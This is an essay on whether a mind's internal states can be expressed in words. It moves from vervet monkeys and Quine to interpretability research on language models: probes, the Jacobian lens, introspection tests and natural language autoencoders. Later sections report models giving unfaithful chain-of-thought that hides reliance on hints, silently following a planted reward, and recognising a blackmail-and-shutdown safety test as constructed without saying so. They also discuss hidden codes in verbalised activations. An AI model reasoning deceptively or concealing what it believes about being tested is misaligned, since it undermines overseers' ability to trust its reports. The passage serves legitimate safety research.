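A third measure compares positions in a space of representations. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) discusses an example from Churchland in which each face has a position in a space. The dimensions are features such as nose width, and faces that look alike are close together. Churchland thought a realistic space for faces would need at least twenty dimensions, but two are enough for an invented vervet. One is how catlike the expected animal is and the other is how strong the urge to climb is, both on a scale from 0 to 10.

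Suppose the monkey's thought is at (8, 8), "Leopard!" at (10, 4), "Danger on the ground!" at (3, 5) and "Climb a tree!" at (0, 10). From the monkey's thought to "Leopard!" is 2 points along one dimension and 4 along the other, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5. Each measure now favors a different sentence:

| Measure | "Leopard!" | "Danger on the ground!" | "Climb a tree!" |
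|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement about cases (out of 8) | 5 | **6** | 4 |
| Simple predictions of climbing (out of 8) | 4 | 3 | **7** |
| Distance from the monkey's thought (smaller is closer) | **4.5** | 5.8 | 8.2 |

The distances depend on how much each dimension counts. If a point of urge counts three times as much as a point of catlikeness, the distances become 12.2, 10.3 and 10.0, and the order reverses, making "Climb a tree!" the closest and "Leopard!" the furthest.

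We can be confident that "Eagle overhead!" is a worse approximation than the other three sentences, because this comparison doesn't depend on these choices. "Eagle overhead!" is false in all eight situations, so it agrees with the monkeys' thought only about the two false alarms. Someone who relied on it would never expect climbing and would be right in five cases, fewer than with any of the other sentences once we allow for what else the monkey knows. If we place it at (0, 0), it is also the furthest from the thought under either way of counting the dimensions.

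The choice among the others depends on what we want the sentence for. A visitor who needs to know what might be nearby could find "Danger on the ground!" most useful, while a photographer who wants a picture of monkeys climbing could find "Climb a tree!" more useful. Reading (a) of "every thought can be expressed" requires only a sentence close enough for a given purpose, and the purpose can also determine what counts as close.

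### Does similarity require something identical?

Fodor and Lepore think that similarity of content can't replace identity of content. Unlike identical things, things that are merely similar are alike only in some respects, and it can matter which. Someone who wants a diamond may refuse a convincing imitation. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very much like one without a tiger, and an animal that responds to both in the same way is in danger.

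Similarity alone doesn't make a sentence roughly true. A dog has a good deal in common with a cat, but someone who calls it a cat hasn't said anything close to the truth. So we can't assume that "Nixon is dead" is roughly true whenever Nixon's condition is similar to being dead. Also, one thing can resemble a second, and the second a third, without the first resembling the third. Cats resemble leopards because both are felines, and leopards resemble explosions because both are dangerous, but cats don't resemble explosions in either of these ways.

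These examples are a good reason not to replace "same content" with "similar content" everywhere. They show that we need to know in what respect a sentence is close to a thought, not that approximations are useless. "Leopard!" and "Danger on the ground!" are both close to the vervet's thought, but only the second would lead us to expect the monkey to climb to escape a cheetah.

Fodor and Lepore's deeper objection is that similarity of content already depends on identity of content. We can compare two positions only if they are in the same space, so the dimensions must mean the same thing for both thinkers. Suppose two people have much the same concept of Nebraska, except that one thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. One person's space has a dimension that the other's lacks, and we can't tell from the geometry how much this matters.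 Or suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on three dimensions, yet we would hesitate to call them similar.

A comparison on only two dimensions may also make a vervet monkey's thought look more like a zoologist's than it is. A zoologist who says "Leopard!" can classify leopards as mammals and say how they are related to lions. The monkey's concept probably lacks these dimensions.

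However, the objection doesn't show that any thought must have an exact sentence. To compare the weights of two bags, we need the same unit for both, but the bags don't have to weigh the same. Similarly, to compare the monkey's thought with the zoologist's, we need dimensions that apply to both, but the thoughts can lie at different points on those dimensions. Measuring closeness by agreement about cases avoids much of the difficulty, because we only need to decide whether each content holds in each case. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, since they let their opponents keep the ordinary notion of what a term applies to.

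### Comparing the shapes of two spaces

Churchland replied that we can compare representations across brains, even when the brains have different numbers of neurons. He relied on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained artificial neural networks to sort the same items into categories. The networks received the items in different codes and had different numbers of internal units, so comparing them unit by unit would have made no sense. Instead, Laakso and Cottrell measured the distances between each network's responses to different items and compared the patterns of distances.

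For example, suppose that in one network the response to a leopard is 2 units from the response to a cheetah and 4 from the response to an eagle, and the cheetah and eagle responses are 5 units apart. In a larger network, the same distances are 4, 8 and 10. Every distance has doubled, so the three responses form a triangle of the same shape, even though the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell found that networks trained on the same task developed similar internal representations in this sense.

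Fodor and Lepore answer that Churchland has confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property the thinker represents, such as being heavy. A method for matching states across brains of different sizes doesn't show that the matching states have similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore say Churchland gives no argument that they do. They add that a pattern of activity that makes an animal with a small brain flee might not do so if the same neurons were part of a larger brain.

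They are right that shape isn't enough. Responses to a lemon, a lime and a coconut could form the same triangle as responses to a leopard, a cheetah and an eagle. But Laakso and Cottrell used more than shape, since they compared the networks' responses to the same items. We could similarly compare a monkey's and a zoologist's responses to leopards, cheetahs, pythons and warthogs. We might find that the monkey groups cheetahs with leopards more closely than the zoologist does, but we wouldn't learn whether the monkey's thought was a warning or a command.

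Researchers also largely disagree about how to make such comparisons. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, they now have many competing methods, some of which test whether two systems arrange their responses in the same shape. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that one widely used method, representational similarity analysis, can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how a system works. Two systems can therefore score as similar on one of these measures while working differently inside.

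### Could rival translations be equally good?

Quine raised a more radical doubt in 1960. He imagined a linguist who hears a stranger say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because whenever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one. The linguist could point to the ears and then the tail, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But someone who prefers "undetached rabbit part" can translate the stranger's word for "same" as "part of the same animal as", and the answers will fit that translation too. Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit all the evidence and still disagree.

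We could likewise translate the vervet's thought as "Leopard!" or "Undetached leopard part!" Both are true in exactly the same situations and lead us to expect the same behavior, so they score equally on agreement and prediction. A linguist also can't ask about the monkey's word for "same", because it doesn't have one.

Quine claimed that, for translation, there is no further fact to discover. If we merely lacked evidence, one of the translations might still be closer, just as there was a definite number of vervets in Amboseli on a particular day in 1900, though we may never know it. Davidson developed Quine's idea through the measurement analogy. *Measuring the Mental* defends that analogy and argues that indeterminacy of meaning is not just a lack of evidence. On Davidson's view, two good translations can assign different sentences to the same thought, as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different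 numbers to the same temperature. Neither has to be wrong, and the facts are whatever the two have in common.

An opponent could reply that a vervet's brain might represent whole animals and not their parts, even if this never affected its behavior. Similarity of position might then distinguish the two translations. But we would first have to know which dimensions of the vervet's brain activity stand for whole animals, and Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of skipping this kind of question. If those dimensions get their meaning only from what the monkey responds to, both translations will fit them equally well. Quine's conclusion is therefore most convincing if only behavior counts as evidence, and harder to assess if facts about the brain count too.

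Even if Quine was right, some sentences would still approximate a thought better than others, though there would be a range of acceptable translations instead of a single correct one. Every acceptable translation of the vervet's thought would have to fit the situations in which the monkey expects a leopard and what it does in response. There might be no fact about whether "Leopard!" or "Undetached leopard part!" was closer to the thought, but "Eagle overhead!" would be further from it than either.

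## Do a language model's words express its internal states?

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude already writes in English, so nobody has to translate its output. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to give every possible next token a probability. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" might get a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe how this works in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then updates the lists in a series of layers. At each layer, the list for one token can take in information from the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" may come to reflect that a cat sat. The numbers a model computes at any point in this process are its activations. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final token to work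 out the probabilities, picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again. How it updates the lists depends on its weights, which are also numbers but stay the same from one conversation to the next. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict text that people wrote, and then to give answers that people rate highly.

The dog guarding its bone is clearly in some state that affects what it does, but it has no sentences, so we have to find one to describe that state. A language model already has sentences, which it learned from people who used them to express their thoughts. If it produces "You are going to miss the last train," we know what the sentence means. But a station loudspeaker can produce the same sentence without believing anything, so we can't tell from the sentence alone whether the model's activations have the same content, or any content at all.

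### Is there anything to express?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites Murray Shanahan's 2022 argument that people shouldn't describe current language models as having beliefs or knowledge. The reason for caution is that predicting that "11:52" is likely to follow "The last train leaves at" is different from believing that the train leaves at 11:52. Someone who believes it can check the timetable and change her mind if she was wrong, which a model that only continues text cannot do. We may still talk about what such a model "believes", as we might say that an elevator thinks it is on the third floor, provided that we don't take this too literally. The objection is weaker for the many current systems that can look up the timetable and correct an earlier answer.

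Goldstein and Levinstein split this question into whether a model has internal representations of the world and whether it acts on them consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. Their best evidence for representations comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or the board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

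A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the activations have content that can be right or wrong, at least about Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models also have beliefs and desires suggestive but inconclusive.

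Chalmers wants to read such states directly from a model's internals. He distinguishes identifying the model's active concepts from identifying its propositional attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a model that expects a war is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, an entry might record that the program has winning as a goal, or that it assigns an 80% probability to winning if it moves its queen.

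The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew every physical fact about him. Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs stated both in Karl's language and in ours. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can record every activation in a model. Chalmers also tries to avoid the dispute about whether models have minds. He points out that even a thermostat in some sense represents the temperature and has a goal, and is willing to count such states as generalized attitudes. So we can ask whether a model's sentence has the same content as its internal state without first deciding whether that state is a belief.

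Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model won't be enough. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones may instead be detecting which sentences experts widely believe, since the two groups overlap so much. One early probe of this kind, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing a negation.

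Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe can't distinguish belief from mere acceptance. Suppose Ana believes the last train leaves at 11:52 but plans her evening as if it left at 11:40, to be safe. She accepts the earlier time without believing it. We could find this out by lowering the stakes, because she would stop using 11:40 if missing the train didn't matter. They conclude that, besides probing a model, we have to watch what it does in many contexts.

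This is a good reason not to call a state a belief just because a probe can read it. It matters less when judging whether a sentence has the right content. If Ana only accepts that the train leaves at 11:40, "The train leaves at 11:40" still expresses what she accepts, and the only mistake would be to add that she believes it.

### Finding what a model could put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper presents the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. The researchers used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. We can think of a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each number in the list. Changing the numbers moves the point in some direction.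 For each token, the lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

To do this, the researchers worked out how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would affect the last layer, and averaged the result over a thousand varied texts. The average is important. Suppose that moving in a certain direction raises the score for "soccer" by 2 in every text. The average effect is then 2. If it raises the score by 6 in a single text and has no effect in the others, the average is only 0.006. The lens therefore picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than something that happens to produce a word in one unusual context. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the calculation is

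scores = U × J × h,

where h is the list of activations, J is the table of average effects on the last layer (a Jacobian, in mathematics) and U is the model's own table for turning the last layer's numbers into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest scores form a list that people can read.

These words often don't appear in the model's output. When the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens showed "orange", but the model wrote only the sentence. In another test, a different Claude model received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its answer, but the lens showed "fake" and "injection" (a "prompt injection" is text planted to manipulate a model). The model apparently had a state it could have put into words but didn't.

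Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether these states cause the model's answers. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction in the activations with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". If the lens had only found a record of a choice made elsewhere in the model, the swap would not have changed the answer.

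Gurnee and colleagues then tested how much of a concept's representation matters for such answers. To represent rugby, for instance, they would take the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about rugby" and subtract the average for 100 other concepts, which gives a list of numbers called a concept vector. They built the closest match they could from 16 of the lens's directions and treated this as the verbalizable part of the vector. It held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Variance depends on squared length, so a part a quarter as long as the whole vector holds about 6% of its variance (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

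The researchers next swapped one item for another using only the verbalizable part or only the remainder. They adjusted both to the same size so that neither would have a larger effect just from being bigger. They ran a similar test with two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "8", the model has to get from webs to spiders, although the word "spider" isn't in the question or the answer. Swapping the lens's spider direction for its ant direction changed the answer to "6".

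| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| Verbalizable part of the vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant verbalizable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The columns use different criteria for success. For naming, a swap succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely next words, so the model wouldn't always have produced it. For the two-step questions, the new answer had to become the most likely one. The last row suggests that the remainder's influence is mostly indirect. Later layers seem to use it to rebuild the concept in a verbalizable form, and the effect almost disappears if the researchers prevent this.

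Surprisingly, directions chosen for their effect on words also carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. But evidence that an internal state causes the word "France", or the reverse, doesn't show that the two have the same content. A better test is whether the state plays the role that a representation of France should play. The researchers swapped the state linked to "France" for the one linked to "China" while the model answered questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. This is hard to explain unless the state stands for the country in some way.

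Across all the concepts, the same kind of swap gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may do some arithmetic outside the verbalizable part, or it may represent small numbers in a way that the lens's directions don't match.

### What is in the other 93%?

The part of the model's internal state that it can't verbalize drives much of its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced Spanish with French in the verbalizable part. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

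A similar test used the width of a line of text. To break its lines in the right place, the model has to track how many characters they contain. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

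So a state that is not in verbalizable form at one moment may be easy to put into words at another. The model can use the width of a line without being ready to state it, and can state it if asked. It would be a mistake to conclude from the figure of 93% that most of what a model represents is inexpressible. Variance measures how much of the vector's size a part accounts for, and gives no indication of how much of the content is there. The remainder might include:

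- information about grammar and other bookkeeping, which seems to make up much of what lies outside the verbalizable part
- the same content as the verbalizable part, in a form that other processes use
- concepts that take more than one token, such as "prompt injection", because the lens has directions only for single tokens
- concepts for which people have no words.

We can't tell from the study how much there is of each. It shows that this part of the vector has little direct effect on what the model reports, but not whether a sentence could express it.

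The lens shows the verbalizable part as separate words rather than a sentence. It might show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how they fit together, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that the model may organize them in ways they can't yet see. Chalmers raises the same problem with "kill" and "humans". If the lens showed "train" and "miss", we couldn't tell whether the model represented that Ana would miss her train, that she wouldn't, or that she wanted to. Other methods, such as natural language autoencoders, produce whole sentences about an activation, but they are more likely to make things up.

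The lens also can't show that a model thinks only in words, because it looks for words and might miss something that works more like a map. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may favor states they can put into words because words are all they can produce, and that models able to generate images might develop a visual equivalent.

The study was inspired by a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, including those that produce speech. Being able to report something is therefore an important sign that a person is conscious of it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see a close parallel in Claude but also list major differences, including that it has no body and no lasting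 memory of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

Independently of their theory, Dehaene and Naccache also point out that people have real but limited access to their own minds. People can describe slow, step-by-step reasoning fairly well, but they often invent explanations for what they do. A visual illusion can affect what someone says about an object's size without affecting how she reaches for it. Dehaene and Naccache think a model may have similar limits, since earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. A model might therefore report the correct sum but be wrong about how it got there.

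### Can a model report what researchers have planted?

When Ana tells her friend what she was thinking, nobody can check whether she is right, but researchers can check a model's report if they have put the state in the model themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers chose 50 words at random and made a concept vector for each. They told the model that it might have an injected thought, added one of the vectors to its activations and asked what it noticed. Sometimes the model reported the right concept.

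*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarizes Jack Lindsey's original findings. The models sometimes reported that something was unusual and occasionally named the planted concept. They never reported a concept in 100 trials with nothing planted, so lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation, although a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials.

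Later studies suggest that noticing a planted concept and naming it are separate abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models with public weights also detected planted concepts at moderate rates, with no false alarms. The models used largely different processes to detect a concept and to identify it, and identification took place in later layers. Detection improved by 53% when the researchers removed the directions that lead a model to refuse requests, and by 75% when they added a specially trained adjustment.

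*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) extended the test to 821 concepts in two large models. When a model reported noticing something, the paper separately scored whether the model named the right concept, named the wrong one or was vague. It concluded that this kind of introspection doesn't depend on the content of what is planted. A model that answers only "Yes, I notice something" gives a true description of its internal state but doesn't express it, like a person who says "There's something on the tip of my tongue."

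A model can also get the content right but be wrong about where it came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) tested models that take in images as well as text. They often reported a planted concept as something in the picture, as if a person thinking about lightning had said she could see some. When the researchers replaced the image's activations with those for a plain gray image by layer 15, the models again reported the concept as planted. Replacing them in later layers didn't have this effect. In another test, the researchers pushed the activations towards the answer "yes". With one version of the question, this made the models report more planted concepts but didn't make them any better at naming the concepts.

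Models are much better at naming some planted states than others. When Gurnee and colleagues planted one of the lens's own directions instead of an ordinary concept vector, the model named the concept in most trials. This makes sense if the model reports only the verbalizable part of a vector, because most of an ordinary concept vector lies outside that part. Training also helps models notice planted states. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested a model trained to do this, using concepts that hadn't come up in its training. The model scored 5.15 on a scale where 0 means it can't tell planted states from normal ones and even 3 would mean few mistakes.

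Despite these results, a correct report may not come from looking inward, because a planted concept can also affect what the model writes before it answers. If the concept is lightning and the model starts writing about storms, it could guess the answer from its own words, as could any other reader. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* therefore discusses comparing the model with an observer that sees only the text. There is good reason to think the model has some special access to its own states only if it does better than the observer. Even then, planted states are unusual, and a model might be better or worse at reporting states that arise normally.

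### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Unlike the lens, this produces whole sentences, often with words such as "probably" or "I need to". Chalmers points out that a chain of thought could at best serve as a ready-made thought log. But it may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, and it probably leaves a lot out.

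Researchers often test this with hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews a study that added a line such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually chose that answer and gave reasons for it. They almost never mentioned the hint, although they would often have chosen a different answer without it. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps looked like a normal calculation, but an analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce that answer.

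*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, in which models trained to reason mentioned a hint less than 20% of the time when they had relied on it. That figure may not hold for current models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* acknowledges that hint tests can also make reasoning look less faithful than it is. A model that doesn't mention a hint has left out one cause of its answer, but some of the steps it wrote down may also have contributed to that answer.

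Models also write unfaithful reasoning when there is no hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for answers that contradicted each other. For example, a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the answers must be wrong, so any reasoning that seems to support both is suspect. The paper's own method also found cases where the written reasoning gave no false explanation but left out something important to the model's decision, so someone who read only the reasoning couldn't have predicted what the model would do.

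People leave things out too. If Ana says she is leaving because it's late, she may not mention that the conversation has become dull, but her sentence can still express one of her reasons exactly. Similarly, a chain of thought could be incomplete even if every sentence in it expressed one of the model's states. The trigonometry example is worse than incomplete, because the written steps present the calculation as the source of the answer when the answer actually came from the hint.

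Written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful in those cases. On other problems it can be "performative", with the model writing many more steps after it has already settled on an answer. Gurnee and colleagues' results fit this. When they suppressed the most active verbalizable directions, the model got much worse at solving math problems without writing out the steps, but writing them out largely prevented this decline. The written steps seemed to hold information the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

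Researchers can test whether a model depends on a written step by deleting it or putting a mistake into it and seeing whether the answer changes. But a step can be necessary without expressing the state that produced it. If Ana's friend adds up the bill on a napkin, he may need to write a small 1 above the second column to get the right total, but the 1 doesn't express what he was thinking when he wrote it.

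## How much of an internal state survives translation into English?

The Jacobian lens shows separate words that a model is ready to use, but not how they fit together, which a complete sentence could make clear. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method called a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short English text and then measures how much of the activation another model can rebuild from the text alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An autoencoder pairs a network that compresses its input into a code, in this case English text, with another that tries to recover the input from the code.

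### From numbers to English and back

The two networks are modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one of the words. It writes four or five short snippets. The second, the reconstructor, receives only these snippets and estimates the original activation as a list of numbers.

Unmodified copies can't do this, because they weren't trained on inputs where an activation from the middle of the model takes the place of a word. In the first stage of training, the researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked it to summarize what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. In the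 second stage, the verbalizer generated different texts without summaries to copy, and got a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's estimate came to the original activation. The reconstructor, in turn, learned to make better estimates from the texts. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving too far from its earlier style.

In this second stage, training adjusts both networks to reduce

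loss = average of |h − ĥ|²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and |h − ĥ|² is the squared distance between them. To judge whether the loss is small, the researchers compare it with the error they would get by ignoring the text and always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. For example, suppose there were only four activations, each made up of two numbers: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each is at a distance of 1 from their average, (0, 0), so always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1. If the reconstructor estimates the first activation as (0.8, 0.4), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. If it does equally well on the other three, the score is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.8.

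Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training. By the end of the second, the autoencoders for three Claude models had reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. The final texts look like English but could still contain a hidden code, for instance in the order of the snippets. To test this, the researchers shuffled the snippets, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly. Cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but that also removes information. So the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

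### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

If the texts describe something the model uses, editing them should help to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text for the line break between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in this text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", though some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

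An activation built from a text about mice might make the model more likely to write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the difference between the activations built from the two versions. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit didn't include one. The result is fragile because the model's behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

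The verbalizer's texts have also led researchers to facts they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The texts referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

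### Right subject, wrong details

The texts also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the texts for several neighboring words. Further training didn't make false claims noticeably rarer.

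The verbalizer may get a detail wrong because the activation doesn't contain it. An activation might represent only that the passage is about a Korean dynasty, and the verbalizer, which learned to write from detailed summaries, then adds a specific book or king. Dennett complained of a similar problem with English, which forces us to choose between "dish" and "bucket" when describing a dog that may not distinguish them. The verbalizer could write "some historical source" instead of naming a book, but then it would omit the name even when the activation contains it.

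Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran into this trade-off when they tried to reduce false claims. One passage described a Korean language event where the winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary verbalizer's text placed the event at Loyola Chicago and also mentioned UC Berkeley. A second verbalizer, rewarded for true claims throughout training, produced "likely university setting", which is correct but would fit thousands of events. When they added the reward only for a short final period of training, the claims became substantially more accurate and the texts only slightly vaguer.

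### What does the score measure?

The fraction of variance explained depends on the distance between activations, and a small distance can make a large difference to the content. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of what the model represents has made it into English. Suppose that the subject of a passage accounts for 90% of the variance, whether someone catches or misses a train accounts for 1%, and the other 9% never gets into the text. A text with the right subject and the right outcome scores 0.91, and one that leaves out the outcome scores 0.90. If the text always gives the opposite outcome, the reconstruction ends up on the wrong side of the average, twice as far from the truth as when the outcome is left out. The squared error for the outcome is then four times as big, and the score is 1 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.87. This is only slightly below 0.90, but a reader would be much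 better off with the text that left out the outcome.

In practice, a text can score well even when some of its details are false. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. Its texts scored 0.84 on a similar scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is exact. Dingeto then made 1,517 specific claims in the texts false, one at a time, and ran the altered texts through the reconstructor. The score fell noticeably for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. If the main test misses as much, the true figure would be roughly 6% to 15%, depending on how large a drop counts. Masking the content words made the score collapse, but paraphrasing the text did not, so the reconstructor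 was relying on the gist.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, filled the summaries used in the first stage of training with entirely implausible statements. After the second stage, 99.3% of the verbalizer's statements were still implausible. Yet *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that this version's fraction of variance explained was 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version. Even in the standard version, only 7.6% of claims were judged plausible, down from 21% after the first stage. These figures come from a small model and depend on another model's judgment of what is plausible, but they show that a high score can be weak evidence that a text is true.

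Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the texts correctly. Suppose we swap "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything the verbalizer writes, and swap them back before the reconstructor sees the text. Then

rebuild(unswap(swap(describe(h)))) = rebuild(describe(h)),

so every reconstruction is the same as before and the score doesn't change, but a human reader now gets the wrong animal every time. The same holds for any other reversible change to the texts.

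The proof shows that such a code is possible, not that real autoencoders use one. In artificial data where Dingeto knew every fact, all five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor that had never been paired with that verbalizer mostly ignored it. The released autoencoders seem less prone to the problem. Denamganaï used the reconstructor for Gemma, another small model, to compare Qwen's texts with possible descriptions, and it did about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor. With Gemma's texts, however, Gemma's own reconstructor did better in one version of the test. Together with the French translations, these results suggest that private codes explain only a little of why texts can score highly without being true.

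Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, give a separate model only the recovered text and ask it questions about the gist and details of the original passage. If the passage was about the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards, "an award ceremony was held" would be enough to answer a question about the gist but not one about the host. A text that named the wrong host would also fail the question about the host. This comes closer to measuring content than variance does, but it measures how much of the passage survives rather than how much of the internal state does. A model's internal state may leave out much of the passage and include things that weren't in it.

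### Does the model believe that it is being tested?

The most interesting claims are about the model itself, and nobody can check those against the passage. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the story might be a test. But the verbalizer's texts included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

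Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in a wider set of transcripts. They ran the verbalizer at 50 random points in each of the model's responses and counted the response if at least one of the 50 texts referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this criterion, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In ordinary coding sessions, only 2 of 50 responses met it, and both came from conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic lowered the count or left it the same each time. The count also rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a state linked to being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. The method can miss cases, since in the blackmail test the model mentioned being tested more often than the verbalizer did.

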